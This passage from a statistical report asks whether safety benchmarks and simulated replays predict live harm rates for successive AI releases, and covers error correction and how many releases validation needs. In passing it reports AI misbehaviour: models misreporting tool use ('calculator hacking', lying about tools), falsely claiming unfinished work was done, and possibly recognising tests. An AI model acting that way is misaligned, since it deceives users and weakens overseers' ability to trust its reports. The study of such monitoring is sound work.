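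The simulation did not clearly beat the benchmark on this measure. Its predictions of the same 23 changes had a correlation of 0.54 with the actual changes. In one case, the simulated rate of self-harm violations fell from 7.3 to 1.3 per 100,000 between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, while the live rate hardly moved. Leaving out that change raises the simulation's correlation to 0.65 and barely affects the benchmark's. The comparison excludes extremism, where the simulation had its clearest advantage.

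Sampling error in the harm rates is not the main reason for these modest correlations. With the sample sizes that Williams and colleagues list, it would contribute about 0.07 to the variance of 0.316, which implies a reliability of about 0.77. The true reliability may be higher, because some samples must have been larger than listed. The published extremism rate for GPT-5 is 0.1 per 100,000, but a single flagged reply among 200,000 would give a rate of 0.5. The reliability estimate leaves out changes in what users ask, which also affected the live rates.

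The researchers reused graders from OpenAI's system cards on live traffic, so errors shared by both measurements could have raised the correlation. The size of this effect can't be estimated from the tables because they contain no human labels.

### The benchmark's own scores changed

In some categories, the benchmark is a noisier measure than the harm rate. For sexual content involving minors, its failure rates of 0.9%, 3.4% and 8.7% are close to what one, four and ten failures in about 115 prompts would produce. If the category is that small, the change that most influences the correlation is a rise from one failure to ten, and two failures instead of one would have made the rise fivefold instead of tenfold.

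OpenAI's later reporting shows the problem more directly, because the failure rates for some of the same models changed. The study took its scores from the GPT-5.4 system card, which lists a 16.3% failure rate for GPT-5.1 on non-violent wrongdoing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) lists 1.0% for the same model. Between the two cards, GPT-5.2's failure rate rose from 2.1% to 7.3% on hate and from 0.9% to 5.2% on sexual content involving minors, while GPT-5.4's scores stayed the same.

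These revisions matter for the comparison with live traffic, since 15 of the 23 changes involve only GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which both sets of scores cover.

| | Scores in the study | Scores in the GPT-5.5 card |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with harm changes, 15 changes | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| R-squared | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Directions right, 13 large changes | 7 | 5 |

(The last row keeps the study's scores for the changes from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, because the newer card does not cover GPT-5.)

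With the newer scores, the benchmark correctly predicts the direction of two fewer changes. GPT-5.4 scores better than GPT-5.2 on hate and on sexual content involving minors, but live violations rose in both categories. Across the 15 changes, the two sets of benchmark changes have a correlation of only 0.63, even though they share GPT-5.4's scores.

OpenAI says that its comparison figures come from the latest versions of older models and that the tests vary somewhat between runs. Some of the difference may therefore reflect real changes to GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after their release. In that case, neither set of scores necessarily describes the versions that users had when OpenAI measured the live rates. To validate a benchmark, a developer would need to score each release once, at the time, and keep the replies.

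The same card gives an example of a grader's error that affects one release more than another. GPT-5.5 failed 13.2% of the hate prompts, more than twice as many as GPT-5.4. OpenAI investigated and traced the score to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. Without that investigation, the result would have looked like a large safety regression.

### Forecasting the rate itself

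A forecast can get the direction right and still be badly wrong about the rate. To compare the forecasts, Williams and colleagues used a score that penalises a forecast according to how improbable it made the observed result. If *p* is the forecast rate and *K* of *N* live replies turn out to be violations, the loss is:

loss = −[*K* × ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) × ln(1 − *p*)]/*N*

A lower loss is better. They predicted that the simulation's average loss would be lower than the no-change forecast's across all 20 categories, and lower than the benchmark's across the nine categories the benchmark covers.

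The first prediction failed. The simulation beat the no-change forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher (*p* = 0.66). Three categories determined the difference in average loss. The last two columns of the table give the loss beyond that of a perfect forecast, multiplied by 100,000.

| Behaviour | Live rate per 100,000 | Simulation | No change | Simulation's extra loss | No-change extra loss |
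|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 127.2 | 267.7 | 105 | 5 |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 73 | 17 |
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | 65.0 | 0.2 | 98 |

Calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, is when the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted that this behavior would almost disappear in GPT-5.4, but it became three times as common, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misstate the results of its tools about three times as often as GPT-5.2. The no-change forecast missed that increase because it assumes rates stay the same.

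The loss gives common behaviours much more weight than rare ones. The simulation's 2.5-fold underestimate of fabricated facts added more to its loss than its 21-fold error on calculator hacking. This is an odd weighting for a developer worried about rare but serious harms. The researchers chose this loss because it suits statistical testing, and they used ratios elsewhere. By ratio, the simulation was closer than the no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. That pattern suits a developer who mainly wants warning of large changes, but nobody knows before release which categories will change a lot.

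By OpenAI's account, the median error across all the forecasts was a factor of 1.5, and the largest errors were roughly ten times as big. Most of the worst errors came from differences between the test environment and the real product. Williams and colleagues checked this by having GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own deployment in the test environment. They estimate that with a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They had sampled from the model through different software than ChatGPT used, a problem they say they have since fixed.

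The benchmark did worse than the simulation, but the evidence for this weakened as the researchers corrected their work. In the next table, the first row uses the forecasts from early March, the second uses the revised forecasts of 20 April, and the third uses the final analysis. Williams and colleagues scored all three in the same way.

| Forecasts | Simulation beats no change | *p* | Simulation beats benchmark | *p* |
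|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| April, blind to results | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

After seeing the live results, the researchers found two mistakes, both of which had favoured the simulation. An error in the program that turned benchmark scores into rates had made the benchmark's forecasts worse. A copying error had put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change forecast look worse than it was. The researchers state that the final *p*-value of 0.047 should not count as confirmation of their prediction, because they made the corrections after seeing the results.

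Once a model passes every prompt, a benchmark can no longer distinguish a small reduction in violations from their elimination, and the largest misses show this weakness. GPT-5.4 failed none of the prompts on non-violent wrongdoing, so the fitted line predicted 0.7 violations per 100,000. The live rate was 11.4, only slightly below GPT-5.2's 13.2. On extremism, the benchmark had already reached zero failures before the series began. The fitted line predicted 0.1 violations per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the live rate was 4.6.

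More realistic simulation did not improve every forecast. At release, OpenAI estimated in its system card that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4's replies would comply with the harassment policy, which implies about 47 violations per 100,000 replies. The study's revised forecast was lower, at 36.5, but the live rate was higher, at 63.4. The comparison is only approximate, because the system card's figure describes the model without OpenAI's other safeguards.

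### Why a correlation of 0.91 says little about change

Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and actual rates, which is much higher than the correlations between changes. But it is calculated across 20 categories, so a forecaster could get a high correlation by knowing only that ChatGPT fabricates facts far more often than it promotes extremism.

The no-change forecast shows how much this matters. It contains no information about the new release, so any correlation it achieves comes from differences between categories that persist from one release to the next. The following figures cover the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, with all rates in logarithms.

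| Comparison with GPT-5.4's live rates | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Simulated rates | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.2's live rates (no change) | 0.87 |

On this measure, replaying a large sample of conversations with the new model was hardly any better than copying the old model's figures. Subtracting the logarithm of GPT-5.2's live rate from the logarithms of the new model's simulated and actual rates isolates the prediction of change. The correlation between predicted and actual change is 0.39, or 0.73 without calculator hacking, so the method looks weak or fairly strong depending on whether that one category is included. Both correlations are probably somewhat too high, because the predicted and actual changes are calculated using the same noisy measurement of GPT-5.2.

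The same check would work for a benchmark. Anyone who presents a pooled correlation between benchmark failures and live harm as validation should also show how well the previous release's harm rates would have predicted the same harm.

### A test with public conversations

Outside researchers cannot replay private ChatGPT conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested WildChat as a public substitute. WildChat is a downloadable collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users got free access to older OpenAI models in return for letting researchers publish their conversations. Sheahan and Carroll, who also worked on the main OpenAI study, took about 100,000 of these conversations and had five newer models (o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) rewrite the last reply. They graded the replies in 19 categories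 and compared the results with rates in deployment.

This uses a fixed public set of prompts, so it is much closer to an ordinary benchmark than a simulation with fresh traffic is. The main difference from an ordinary benchmark is that nobody selected the prompts for difficulty.

Across models and categories, WildChat rates had a correlation of 0.65 with live rates, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11. This correlation also pools categories, so it is more useful to rank the five models within each category, once by WildChat rate and once by live rate. Across 18 categories, the average correlation between the two rankings was 0.57, far higher than expected if they were unrelated. Public prompts therefore contained information about which of OpenAI's models misbehaved more.

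The same calculation for Challenging Prompts, across four releases and the eight categories with non-zero scores, gives an average rank correlation of 0.35. Correlations for individual categories range from 0.8 for self-harm and non-violent wrongdoing to −0.8 for violent wrongdoing. The categories and models differ, so the comparison is not a fair one, but it weakly suggests that ordinary conversations may be better prompts for this purpose than difficult ones.

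Two measures can rank models similarly because both follow a trend. For a developer's decision, it matters more how often predictions from WildChat identified the better of two models. Williams and colleagues found that the predictions were right 63.9% of the time across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, where guessing would give 50%. They also found that WildChat's predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent private traffic.

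WildChat was least accurate for behaviour that depends on tools. In six agent-related categories, such as claiming to have finished work or to be working in the background, Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories. People in 2023 rarely asked a chatbot to carry out long tasks, so the old conversations give a new model few chances to misreport them. A benchmark made from past use will have this weakness whenever a new release changes what people use the product for.

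The researchers also ran 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts and asked GPT-5.4 to flag anything it considered misaligned. Eleven of those models also had published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes scenarios. The two rankings were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.97, but there were no live rates from the other companies to check either test against. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that how models behave in ordinary chat may indicate something about how they behave when the stakes are high, or that both tests mostly measure general quality. Newer models did better on both tests, which would produce much of the agreement under either explanation.

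### Changes to agents that write code

Chat is easier to replay than the work of an agent that edits files and runs programs, which may take hundreds of actions in one task, with each result affecting what it does next. To replay such work, Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They could not let an unreleased model act on live systems, so they had a second language model simulate the response to each action. The second model had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that date and a database of past responses.

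With all this help, another model that compared real and simulated sessions mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, about as often as by guessing. Without the help, the rate was 11.6%. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own sessions with GPT-5.4, the rates of misconduct were close to the real ones.

That checks the test environment, which was necessary after the failure with calculator hacking. It does not yet test a forecast, which requires replaying sessions with a new model and comparing the result with that model's later conduct. For GPT-5.5, the replay predicted slightly more misconduct than for GPT-5.4 in several categories, nearly all of it minor. OpenAI warned alongside the corresponding chat forecasts for GPT-5.5 that its estimates sometimes contained significant bias.

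### Headlines and customer support

Product experiments allow a cleaner comparison than successive releases because companies can assign users at random, but the outcomes they measure are usually commercial. In Schultzberg's Upworthy headline test, a language model's clarity ratings had an R-squared of only 0.023 with clicks, even after correction for noise.

He started with 4,873 experiments, removed those from a period when the random assignment had failed and those with too few readers, and kept one pair of headlines from each of the remaining 183. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rated each headline five times on a scale from 0 to 100.

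Schultzberg then calculated the surrogate threshold effect, here the smallest improvement in the rating that would make a rise in clicks at least 90% likely. The threshold was 134 points, but two ratings can differ by at most 100, so no headline could have qualified. A company using this rule would have sent every change to a live experiment. Schultzberg also split the headlines into ten kinds of change, with between 9 and 27 experiments in each. The highest R-squared among these groups was 0.15, and he could not rule out the absence of a relationship in any of them.

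The Upworthy data include many randomised comparisons, but nobody had designed the rating to predict clicks. In the OpenAI data, the benchmark and the outcome concern the same kinds of misbehaviour, so a relationship is more plausible, but three changes from one release to the next are too few to measure it well.

Customer support is closer to the way companies now use language models. Schultzberg points to a 2026 paper by Gupta and colleagues on support agents for a service with 100 million users. The paper compares changes in a language model's grades with changes in business outcomes across versions the company had deployed, which is the pairing a trial-level test needs.

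A business outcome can improve while users are harmed, for example if an agent closes more complaints by giving confident but wrong advice. OpenAI's live rates are a closer measure of harm, but they count flagged replies, so the correlation of 0.59 doesn't show whether benchmark scores predict injury.

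## How can the correlation be corrected, and how many releases does that take?

An analyst can correct the correlation by estimating how much the errors add to the variances and the covariance, then subtracting those amounts. This works well with hundreds of measured changes between releases. With five changes, an analyst can conclude almost nothing, and with ten, can detect a relationship only if it is strong and the developer has measured the changes almost exactly. Thirty changes are usually enough to show that a benchmark and harm are related, but not how closely.

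### Subtracting the errors

Suppose a developer has updated a model six times and compared each new version with the previous one, using fresh prompts and a separate A/B test each time. The errors in one comparison are then independent of those in the next. The figures are invented, and negative numbers mean fewer failures or less harm.

| Update | Change in benchmark failure rate (points) | Change in harm rate (per 100,000) |
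|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +6 |
| 2 | −4 | −1 |
| 3 | −5 | −10 |
| 4 | +3 | +4 |
| 5 | −2 | +2 |
| 6 | +1 | −7 |

The benchmark changes have a variance of 10, the harm changes have a variance of 40, and their covariance is 11. The raw R-squared is therefore 11²/(10 × 40), or 0.30.

The developer also knows the standard errors, which are 2 points for each benchmark change and 4 per 100,000 for each harm change. Squaring them gives error variances of 4 and 16. The variance-only correction subtracts these from the observed variances, leaving 6 and 24, and keeps the covariance at 11. R-squared rises to 11²/(6 × 24), or 0.84.

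That figure is right only if the two sets of errors are uncorrelated. Suppose the same grader marked both the benchmark and the live conversations, and a check against human labels suggests that the errors have a correlation of 0.5. Their covariance is then 0.5 × 2 × 4 = 4. The full correction also subtracts this from the covariance between the two measures, which falls to 7, and R-squared falls to 0.34.

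| | Benchmark variance | Harm variance | Covariance | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 10 | 40 | 11 | 0.30 |
| Variance-only correction | 6 | 24 | 11 | 0.84 |
| Full correction | 6 | 24 | 7 | 0.34 |

When the standard errors differ between updates, the analyst subtracts the average of their squares. The method needs no records of individual prompts or users, but it does need accurate standard errors. In one of Schultzberg's simulations, the reported standard errors were 20% too small, and the corrected R-squared averaged 0.34 when the true value was 0.60.

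A chain of releases needs a further adjustment because the errors in neighbouring changes are negatively correlated, which spreads the estimates further apart. If all releases are measured with equal precision, the errors in *n* successive changes add (*n* + 1)/*n* times their average variance to the observed variance. For three changes, that is a third more than the simple correction removes.

### Random-effects models and Netflix's estimators

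A bivariate random-effects model removes the errors by fitting a distribution instead of subtracting. It assumes that the two estimated changes for update *i* follow a joint normal distribution:

(*a*ᵢ, *b*ᵢ) ~ Normal(mean (*α*, *β*), covariance *D* + Ωᵢ)

Here *D* is the covariance matrix of the true changes, and Ωᵢ is the error covariance matrix for that update. Ωᵢ contains the two squared standard errors and the covariance between the errors. The analyst supplies each Ωᵢ, and a program searches for the means and *D* that make the observed changes most probable. The trial-level R-squared is then calculated from *D*. This is the second stage of the Buyse-Molenberghs framework with measurement error included, whereas the plain second-stage regression treats every Ωᵢ as zero.

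The model gives more weight to precisely measured updates, and the search can be restricted to valid covariance matrices so that it never returns a negative variance. The estimated R-squared can still be 1, or the search can fail to converge. Shi, Renfro and colleagues (2011) report in *Comparative Assessment of Trial-level Surrogacy Measures for Candidate Time-to-event Surrogate Endpoints* that the available program for Burzykowski's error-adjusted R-squared "suffers convergence issues in many realistic settings".

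Bibaut and colleagues developed three estimators for Netflix's experiments, each of which suits different data.

Their total-covariance estimator is the full correction, simplified by assuming that a single error covariance matrix, scaled for the number of users, applies to every experiment. That is reasonable for a company whose experiments all draw on the same subscribers, because the company can estimate the matrix from millions of people. In tests on random subsamples of Netflix's experiments, the correction reduced the median absolute bias in the covariance by about 63%, measured against the corrected covariance from the full-size experiments. AI releases would each need a separate matrix, because the error in a harm rate depends on the rate itself and on how many replies the developer graded.

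The jackknife estimator does not need an error matrix. For each user, the analyst calculates the treatment effect from everyone else in the experiment and multiplies it by that user's own contribution to the effect, then averages the products. No user's random variation is multiplied by itself, so on average only the real effects remain. The method allows the noise to differ between experiments, but it requires individual records and a lot of computing. A developer could apply it to prompts to estimate the true variance of the benchmark changes, and to users to estimate the true variance of the harm changes.

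The limited-information maximum likelihood estimator rescales the two measures so that their errors are uncorrelated and equally large, then fits the line with the smallest perpendicular distances to the points. It requires the error covariance matrix only up to a scale factor. In Bibaut and colleagues' simulations, it was the most precise estimator when the surrogates carried the whole effect of each change on the outcome, but it was badly biased when changes also affected the outcome in other ways. If a single benchmark carried the whole effect in this linear model, the true changes would lie exactly on a line and the trial-level R-squared would be 1, so the estimator assumes the result that a validation study is meant to test. A developer could use it to estimate how much harm falls per point of benchmark improvement, but only for a benchmark already known to be a nearly perfect surrogate.

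### Splitting the data

Splitting each experiment in two removes shared sampling error without having to estimate it. Provenzano estimated the effect on the fast metric from one half of the customers and the effect on the slow metric from the other half, so the covariance between the two sets of estimates needed no correction. Swapping the halves gives a second covariance to average with the first.

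The variances come from the same split. Each metric has two independent estimates per experiment, and the covariance between them estimates the variance of the true effects. With subscripts 1 and 2 for the halves:

R-squared = Cov(*a*₁, *b*₂)² / [Cov(*a*₁, *a*₂) × Cov(*b*₁, *b*₂)]

Each estimate now uses half as many customers, which makes the corrected correlation noisier, and it can exceed 1. Even with 262 experiments, 16 of Provenzano's 69 candidate metrics had corrected correlations above 1, the highest being 1.43. Provenzano therefore used these figures only to rank the candidates.

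For an AI benchmark, test prompts and live conversations are usually separate samples already. Splitting each sample in half would still help estimate the variances, because the analyst could measure the noise directly by comparing the halves instead of trusting a formula for the standard error. But if one grader marks both halves, any bias it has towards a particular release appears in both, and the calculation counts that bias as real variation.

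### How the corrections fail

Leaving out one update from the invented series shows how unstable these corrections are.

| Updates included | Raw R-squared | Variance-only | Full correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 0.30 | 0.84 | 0.34 |
| Without update 3 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Without update 6 | 0.68 | 1.78 | 1.05 |

Without update 3, the fully corrected covariance is slightly negative, which would mean that a better benchmark score goes with more harm. Without update 6, the full correction gives an impossible R-squared, even with the correct standard errors and error covariance.

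An R-squared above 1 means that the corrected figures cannot be the variances and covariance of any real quantities. Schultzberg's procedure replaces such a result with 1. A developer who published only that number would be presenting a failed calculation as evidence of a perfect benchmark.

The corrected variance can also be negative. If the standard error of each harm change had been 7 instead of 4, the error variance would have been 49. Subtracting that from the observed 40 leaves −9, so the corrected R-squared is undefined. This can happen even when the standard error is right, because the observed variance of a few changes is a rough estimate and may by chance be smaller than the error variance.

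The same problem occurs in large archives when the outcome is noisy enough. Provenzano applied the total-covariance correction to 262 experiments whose slow metric had a reliability of about 0.10. For six of the 69 candidates, the corrected correlation was above 1, which is impossible. These six had seemed to track the slow metric best, so their correlations had the least room to rise before passing 1. When Provenzano repeatedly drew random sets of experiments from the archive, the correction failed in 42.5% of cases.

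Schultzberg suggests two warning signs. One is that many randomly redrawn sets of experiments give impossible covariance matrices. The other is that the noise in the outcome is much larger than the variation in outcomes that the benchmark leaves unexplained.

### What 5, 10, 30 and 200 changes can establish

Schultzberg simulated 1,000 records of 200 product changes each, with unrelated errors. The table gives the results for a true R-squared of 0.50. "Typical error" is the root-mean-square difference between the estimate and the truth.

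| Reliability of both measures | Average raw R-squared | Average corrected R-squared | Typical error, raw | Typical error, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.28 |

The correction brings the average estimate close to the true value, but individual estimates still vary a lot. With reliabilities of one third and a true R-squared of 0.20, the correction raised the typical error from 0.17 to 0.24.

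Such errors shrink roughly with the square root of the number of changes. At 30 changes, the corrected estimate in the top row would have a typical error of about 0.28, which is about the same as the error from picking a number between 0 and 1 at random (0.29).

Confidence intervals lead to a similar conclusion. In the next table, the true R-squared is 0.60 (a correlation of 0.77), and the sample happens to match the truth. The "noisy" column uses the reliabilities from Schultzberg's customer-support example, 0.8 for the benchmark and 0.5 for the outcome. It treats these reliabilities as known and the errors as unrelated, so real intervals would be wider. The last two columns give the chance that the corrected variance of the changes in harm is negative, if the changes are independent and normally distributed.

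| Changes | Interval for the correlation, exact measurement | Interval, noisy measurement | Negative harm variance, reliability 0.5 | Negative harm variance, reliability 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.34 to 0.98 | −1 to 1 | 26% | 48% |
| 10 | 0.28 to 0.94 | −0.32 to 1 | 12% | 38% |
| 30 | 0.57 to 0.89 | 0.25 to 1 | 1% | 23% |
| 200 | 0.71 to 0.82 | 0.60 to 0.93 | under 0.1% | 2% |

With five changes, a developer could not rule out that better scores go with more harm, even if both measures were exact. Ten changes would be enough to show that better scores go with less harm if the measures were exact, but not if they were noisy. Thirty changes would be enough even with noisy measures, but the R-squared could still be anywhere between 0.06 and 1.

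To have an 80% chance of detecting this relationship, the developer would need about 11 exactly measured changes or 31 noisy ones. Meeting IQWiG's standard takes many more, because the whole interval for the correlation must be at or above 0.85. If the benchmark's true correlation were 0.95, the developer would need about 27 exactly measured changes to have an 80% chance of meeting the standard. If it were 0.90, the developer would need about 170.

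OpenAI's GPT-5 series had three changes in the seven months from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. At that rate, 30 changes would take about six years, and the last models would probably differ too much from the first for one relationship to hold across all of them. A developer could collect comparisons faster by including minor updates and testing unreleased versions on small groups of users, but minor updates tend to have small effects, which lowers the reliabilities.

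Medical statisticians have used simulations to study how many trials are needed, with similar results. Shi and colleagues simulated cancer trials of 2,000 patients each, setting the true trial-level R-squared at 0.90. The raw estimate had a typical error of about 0.04 with 36 trials and 0.16 with six. With six trials, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 86% of the time.

The range of treatment effects mattered more than the number of trials. When all 50 simulated treatments had similar effects, the raw estimates averaged about 0.69 instead of 0.90, and only 7% of the intervals contained the true value. Developers who compare neighbouring releases should expect the same problem, because the true differences between those releases may be small compared with the errors.

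Shi and colleagues also analysed six real colon cancer trials, with time to recurrence as the surrogate and survival as the true endpoint. They estimated an R-squared of 0.90, with an interval from 0.37 to 0.99. When they simulated trials of the same size and kind with a true R-squared of 0.90, the estimates averaged 0.49. They suggest that the surrogate may be excellent, since their methods tend to underestimate R-squared, but they do not consider the evidence compelling.

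More patients per trial cannot fully replace more trials. In simulations reported in *Evaluation of surrogacy in the multi-trial setting based on information theory*, where the true R-squared was 0.90, five trials of 60 patients typically gave an interval from 0.40 to 1.00, and five trials of 300 patients gave 0.50 to 1.00.

Some researchers make up for a shortage of trials by dividing the ones they have. *Validation of Minimal Residual Disease as Surrogate Endpoint for Event-Free Survival* cites a minimum of ten trials for estimating trial-level association. The study had only two large leukaemia trials, so it grouped the hospitals by region and treated the resulting 28 groups as trials. Dividing a chatbot's users by country would not help in the same way, because the benchmark gives one score per release. Data from 28 countries would provide 28 changes in harm but only one change in benchmark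 score to compare them with.

### Measuring prediction error instead

When R-squared is this unstable, a developer can more practically measure how far off the benchmark's predictions of harm would have been. The developer leaves out one update, fits a line to the rest, uses the line to predict the omitted update's change in harm from its change in benchmark score, and repeats this for every update. The resulting prediction error is in units of harm, and it can be calculated even when the corrected variances are negative.

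For the six invented updates, the benchmark-based predictions of the measured harm changes have a root-mean-square error of 7.0 per 100,000. Ignoring the benchmark and predicting each update's change as the average of the other five gives an error of 6.9. The benchmark therefore did not improve the predictions, although its raw R-squared was 0.30 and the variance-only correction raised that to 0.84.

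Part of the 7.0 is noise in the measured harm changes, which have a standard error of 4, but this noise affects both methods equally. A greater concern is error shared by the benchmark and the harm measure. If one grader marks both, the benchmark will seem to predict harm when it is partly predicting the grader's mistakes. The analyst can avoid this by checking the predictions against harm labels from someone else. The comparison between the two methods is also uncertain because it uses only six updates, so it is a reason for caution about the benchmark but doesn't prove the benchmark useless.

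The surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a real benefit, is another measure based on prediction. According to *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints*, Burzykowski and Buyse proposed it in response to two objections that Gail and colleagues raised to R-squared. The first was that a perfect value of 1 never occurs in practice, and nobody knows what lower value is enough. The second was that any value below 1 leaves some uncertainty about a new treatment's effect, however much data the analyst collects, whereas a large enough trial of the true endpoint can make that uncertainty arbitrarily small.

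The threshold may also be less sensitive to noise. *Is blood pressure reduction a valid surrogate endpoint for stroke prevention?* fitted trials with a regression that allows for errors in both variables and found the threshold more robust to measurement error than R-squared.

Technology companies sometimes test decisions instead of predictions. Sigerson and colleagues describe how an analyst can apply a rule such as "launch if the fast metric rises" to past experiments and calculate what it would have done to the long-run outcome. This requires no model of how the fast metric and the outcome are related, but the decision and the outcome need separate samples, or shared error will make the rule look better than it is.

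### Why a better estimate can give a worse ranking

A developer may want to choose the best of several benchmarks rather than measure how good any one is. Provenzano found that removing shared error can make this choice worse, even though it improves the estimate of the true covariance.

An example from the study explains the result. Candidate A is truly better than candidate B, and it also has more shared error.

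| | Candidate A | Candidate B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True covariance with the slow metric | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Covariance of the errors | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Expected raw covariance | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

On average, both the raw and the corrected figures put A ahead. But with a limited number of experiments, each raw covariance varies randomly around its expected value. Subtracting the covariance of the errors shrinks the gap between the candidates from 0.8 to 0.2 without reducing that variation. To rank the candidates correctly as often as the raw figures do, the corrected figures therefore need a standard error four times smaller, which takes sixteen times as many experiments.

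Provenzano then simulated archives with the same characteristics as the real one and gave every correction the exact error covariances. The table shows how often each method, given 262 experiments, put a random pair of candidates in the right order.

| Method | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| Slope corrected only for the candidate's own error variance | 85% |
| Raw correlation | 82% |
| Random-effects correlation | 72% |
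| Total-covariance slope | 73% |
| Fully corrected covariance, divided by the candidate's true standard deviation | 64% |

On average, the random-effects model estimated the true correlation with almost no bias, while the raw correlation was too low by 0.19. However, the model's individual estimates varied more, which put candidates in the wrong order. With only 20 experiments, the model's typical error was 0.83, compared with 0.35 for the raw correlation.

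The raw correlation's advantage came from shared error. When Provenzano removed that error from the simulation, the raw correlation ordered only 60% of pairs correctly and fell behind most of the corrections. With unlimited experiments, the last method in the table would order every pair correctly, and the raw correlation would order 91% correctly. Tests on separate sets of real experiments mostly agreed with the simulations, but no single difference between a correction and the raw correlation was statistically significant.

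These results do not justify reading a raw correlation as a measure of validity. In the example, the raw figures rank A and B correctly but give A a covariance twice its true value.

The ranking itself depends on better candidates having more shared error. A third candidate with no true covariance with the slow metric but an error covariance of 1.5 would have a raw covariance of 1.5 and rank ahead of B. Provenzano's archive had enough data to check that shared error usually favoured the right metrics. Shared error arose there because both metrics described the same customers, and the relationship between the two metrics across customers may give some indication of how product changes affect both.

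A shared grader's bias has no such connection with harm. If a grader is too lenient towards one release's polished style, a benchmark with many prompts that elicit polished answers will share more error with the harm rate without predicting harm any better. Before using shared error to choose a benchmark, a developer would have to show that it is larger for benchmarks that predict harm better.

### Designing evaluations that need less correction

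Better measurement brings the raw and corrected figures closer together, so the choice of correction matters less. Suppose the developer in the invented example halved every standard error and the correlation between the errors stayed at 0.5. The expected raw R-squared would rise from 0.30 to 0.33, the figure from the variance-only correction would fall from 0.84 to 0.44, and the figure from the full correction would stay at 0.34. Four times as many prompts and conversations would halve the sampling errors, but the developer would also need to make the grader twice as consistent between releases.

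Using one grader for the benchmark replies and another for the live conversations can remove the error that the two sets of scores share. If both graders mark everything, the analyst can pair the first grader's benchmark scores with the second grader's harm rates, then do the reverse and average the two covariances. This applies the split-sample method to graders instead of customers. It works only if the graders make unrelated mistakes, and two language models with similar training may both favour the same style. Human labels for a sample of the live replies would be a better check.

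**Separate prompts** keep the sampling errors in the benchmark scores and harm rates unrelated. The developer can take the benchmark prompts from conversations that aren't used to calculate any harm rate, and use the same prompts for every release.

The developer can measure the errors directly with **repeated runs**, scoring one release twice as though it were two releases, with a new sample of conversations each time. The true change is zero, so over many such pairs the variances and covariance of the measured changes are those of the errors. Repeated runs also capture noise that the usual formulas leave out, such as changes in equipment or traffic. But they can't show whether the grader is more lenient with one release than another, because the release stays the same. To check that, the developer needs people to relabel replies from several releases.

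Outside analysts could make the full correction if developers published five numbers for each release and harm category: the benchmark failure rate, the harm rate, their two standard errors and the covariance between the errors. If errors in different releases are independent, analysts could use these numbers to calculate the error in every change between releases, including the error that successive changes share because they have a release in common.

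## Could a benchmark be trusted to decide a release without measuring harm afterwards?

A good benchmark score could justify a provisional release, but the developer would still have to measure harm afterwards. Otherwise, nobody would notice if the benchmark stopped predicting harm. That is a serious risk for general-purpose models, because a new model may have different abilities and uses from earlier ones and may be better at recognising when it is being tested.

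### A rule for releasing, rejecting or testing a change

Schultzberg proposes a rule for deciding which product changes need an A/B test. For each proposed change, the developer runs the benchmark and calculates the probability that the true effect on the outcome is zero or worse. If that probability is at most 10%, the developer releases the change without an A/B test. If the probability that the change helps is at most 10%, the developer rejects it. All other changes go to an A/B test. The developer can choose a threshold other than 10%.

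Suppose that higher values are better on both measures, and that true effects and errors are normally distributed. Let *ᾱ* and *β̄* be the average true effects of changes on the benchmark and the outcome. If a new change has a measured benchmark effect of *a*, its predicted effect on the outcome is:

predicted effect = *β̄* + [Cov(*α*, *β*)/Var(*a*)] × (*a* − *ᾱ*)

The true effect varies around this prediction with variance *V*:

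*V* = Var(*β*) − Cov(*α*, *β*)²/Var(*a*)

A normally distributed quantity has a 10% chance of falling more than 1.28 standard deviations below its mean. The developer can therefore release a change if its predicted effect is at least 1.28√*V*, which puts the threshold for the benchmark at:

release threshold = *ᾱ* + (1.28√*V* − *β̄*) × Var(*a*)/Cov(*α*, *β*)

This is a surrogate threshold effect that also allows for error in the new benchmark score. Replacing 1.28 with −1.28 gives the threshold for rejection.

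In the customer-support example, Var(*a*) is 5, Var(*β*) is 0.09, and the R-squared of 0.60 implies a covariance of 0.465. √*V* is therefore 0.216. The true effects average 0.5 points on the benchmark and 0.05 points on the resolution rate. The release threshold is then 0.5 + (1.28 × 0.216 − 0.05) × 5/0.465, or 2.94 points, and the rejection threshold is −3.02 points.

| True R-squared | Release threshold (points) | Released | Rejected | Sent to an A/B test |
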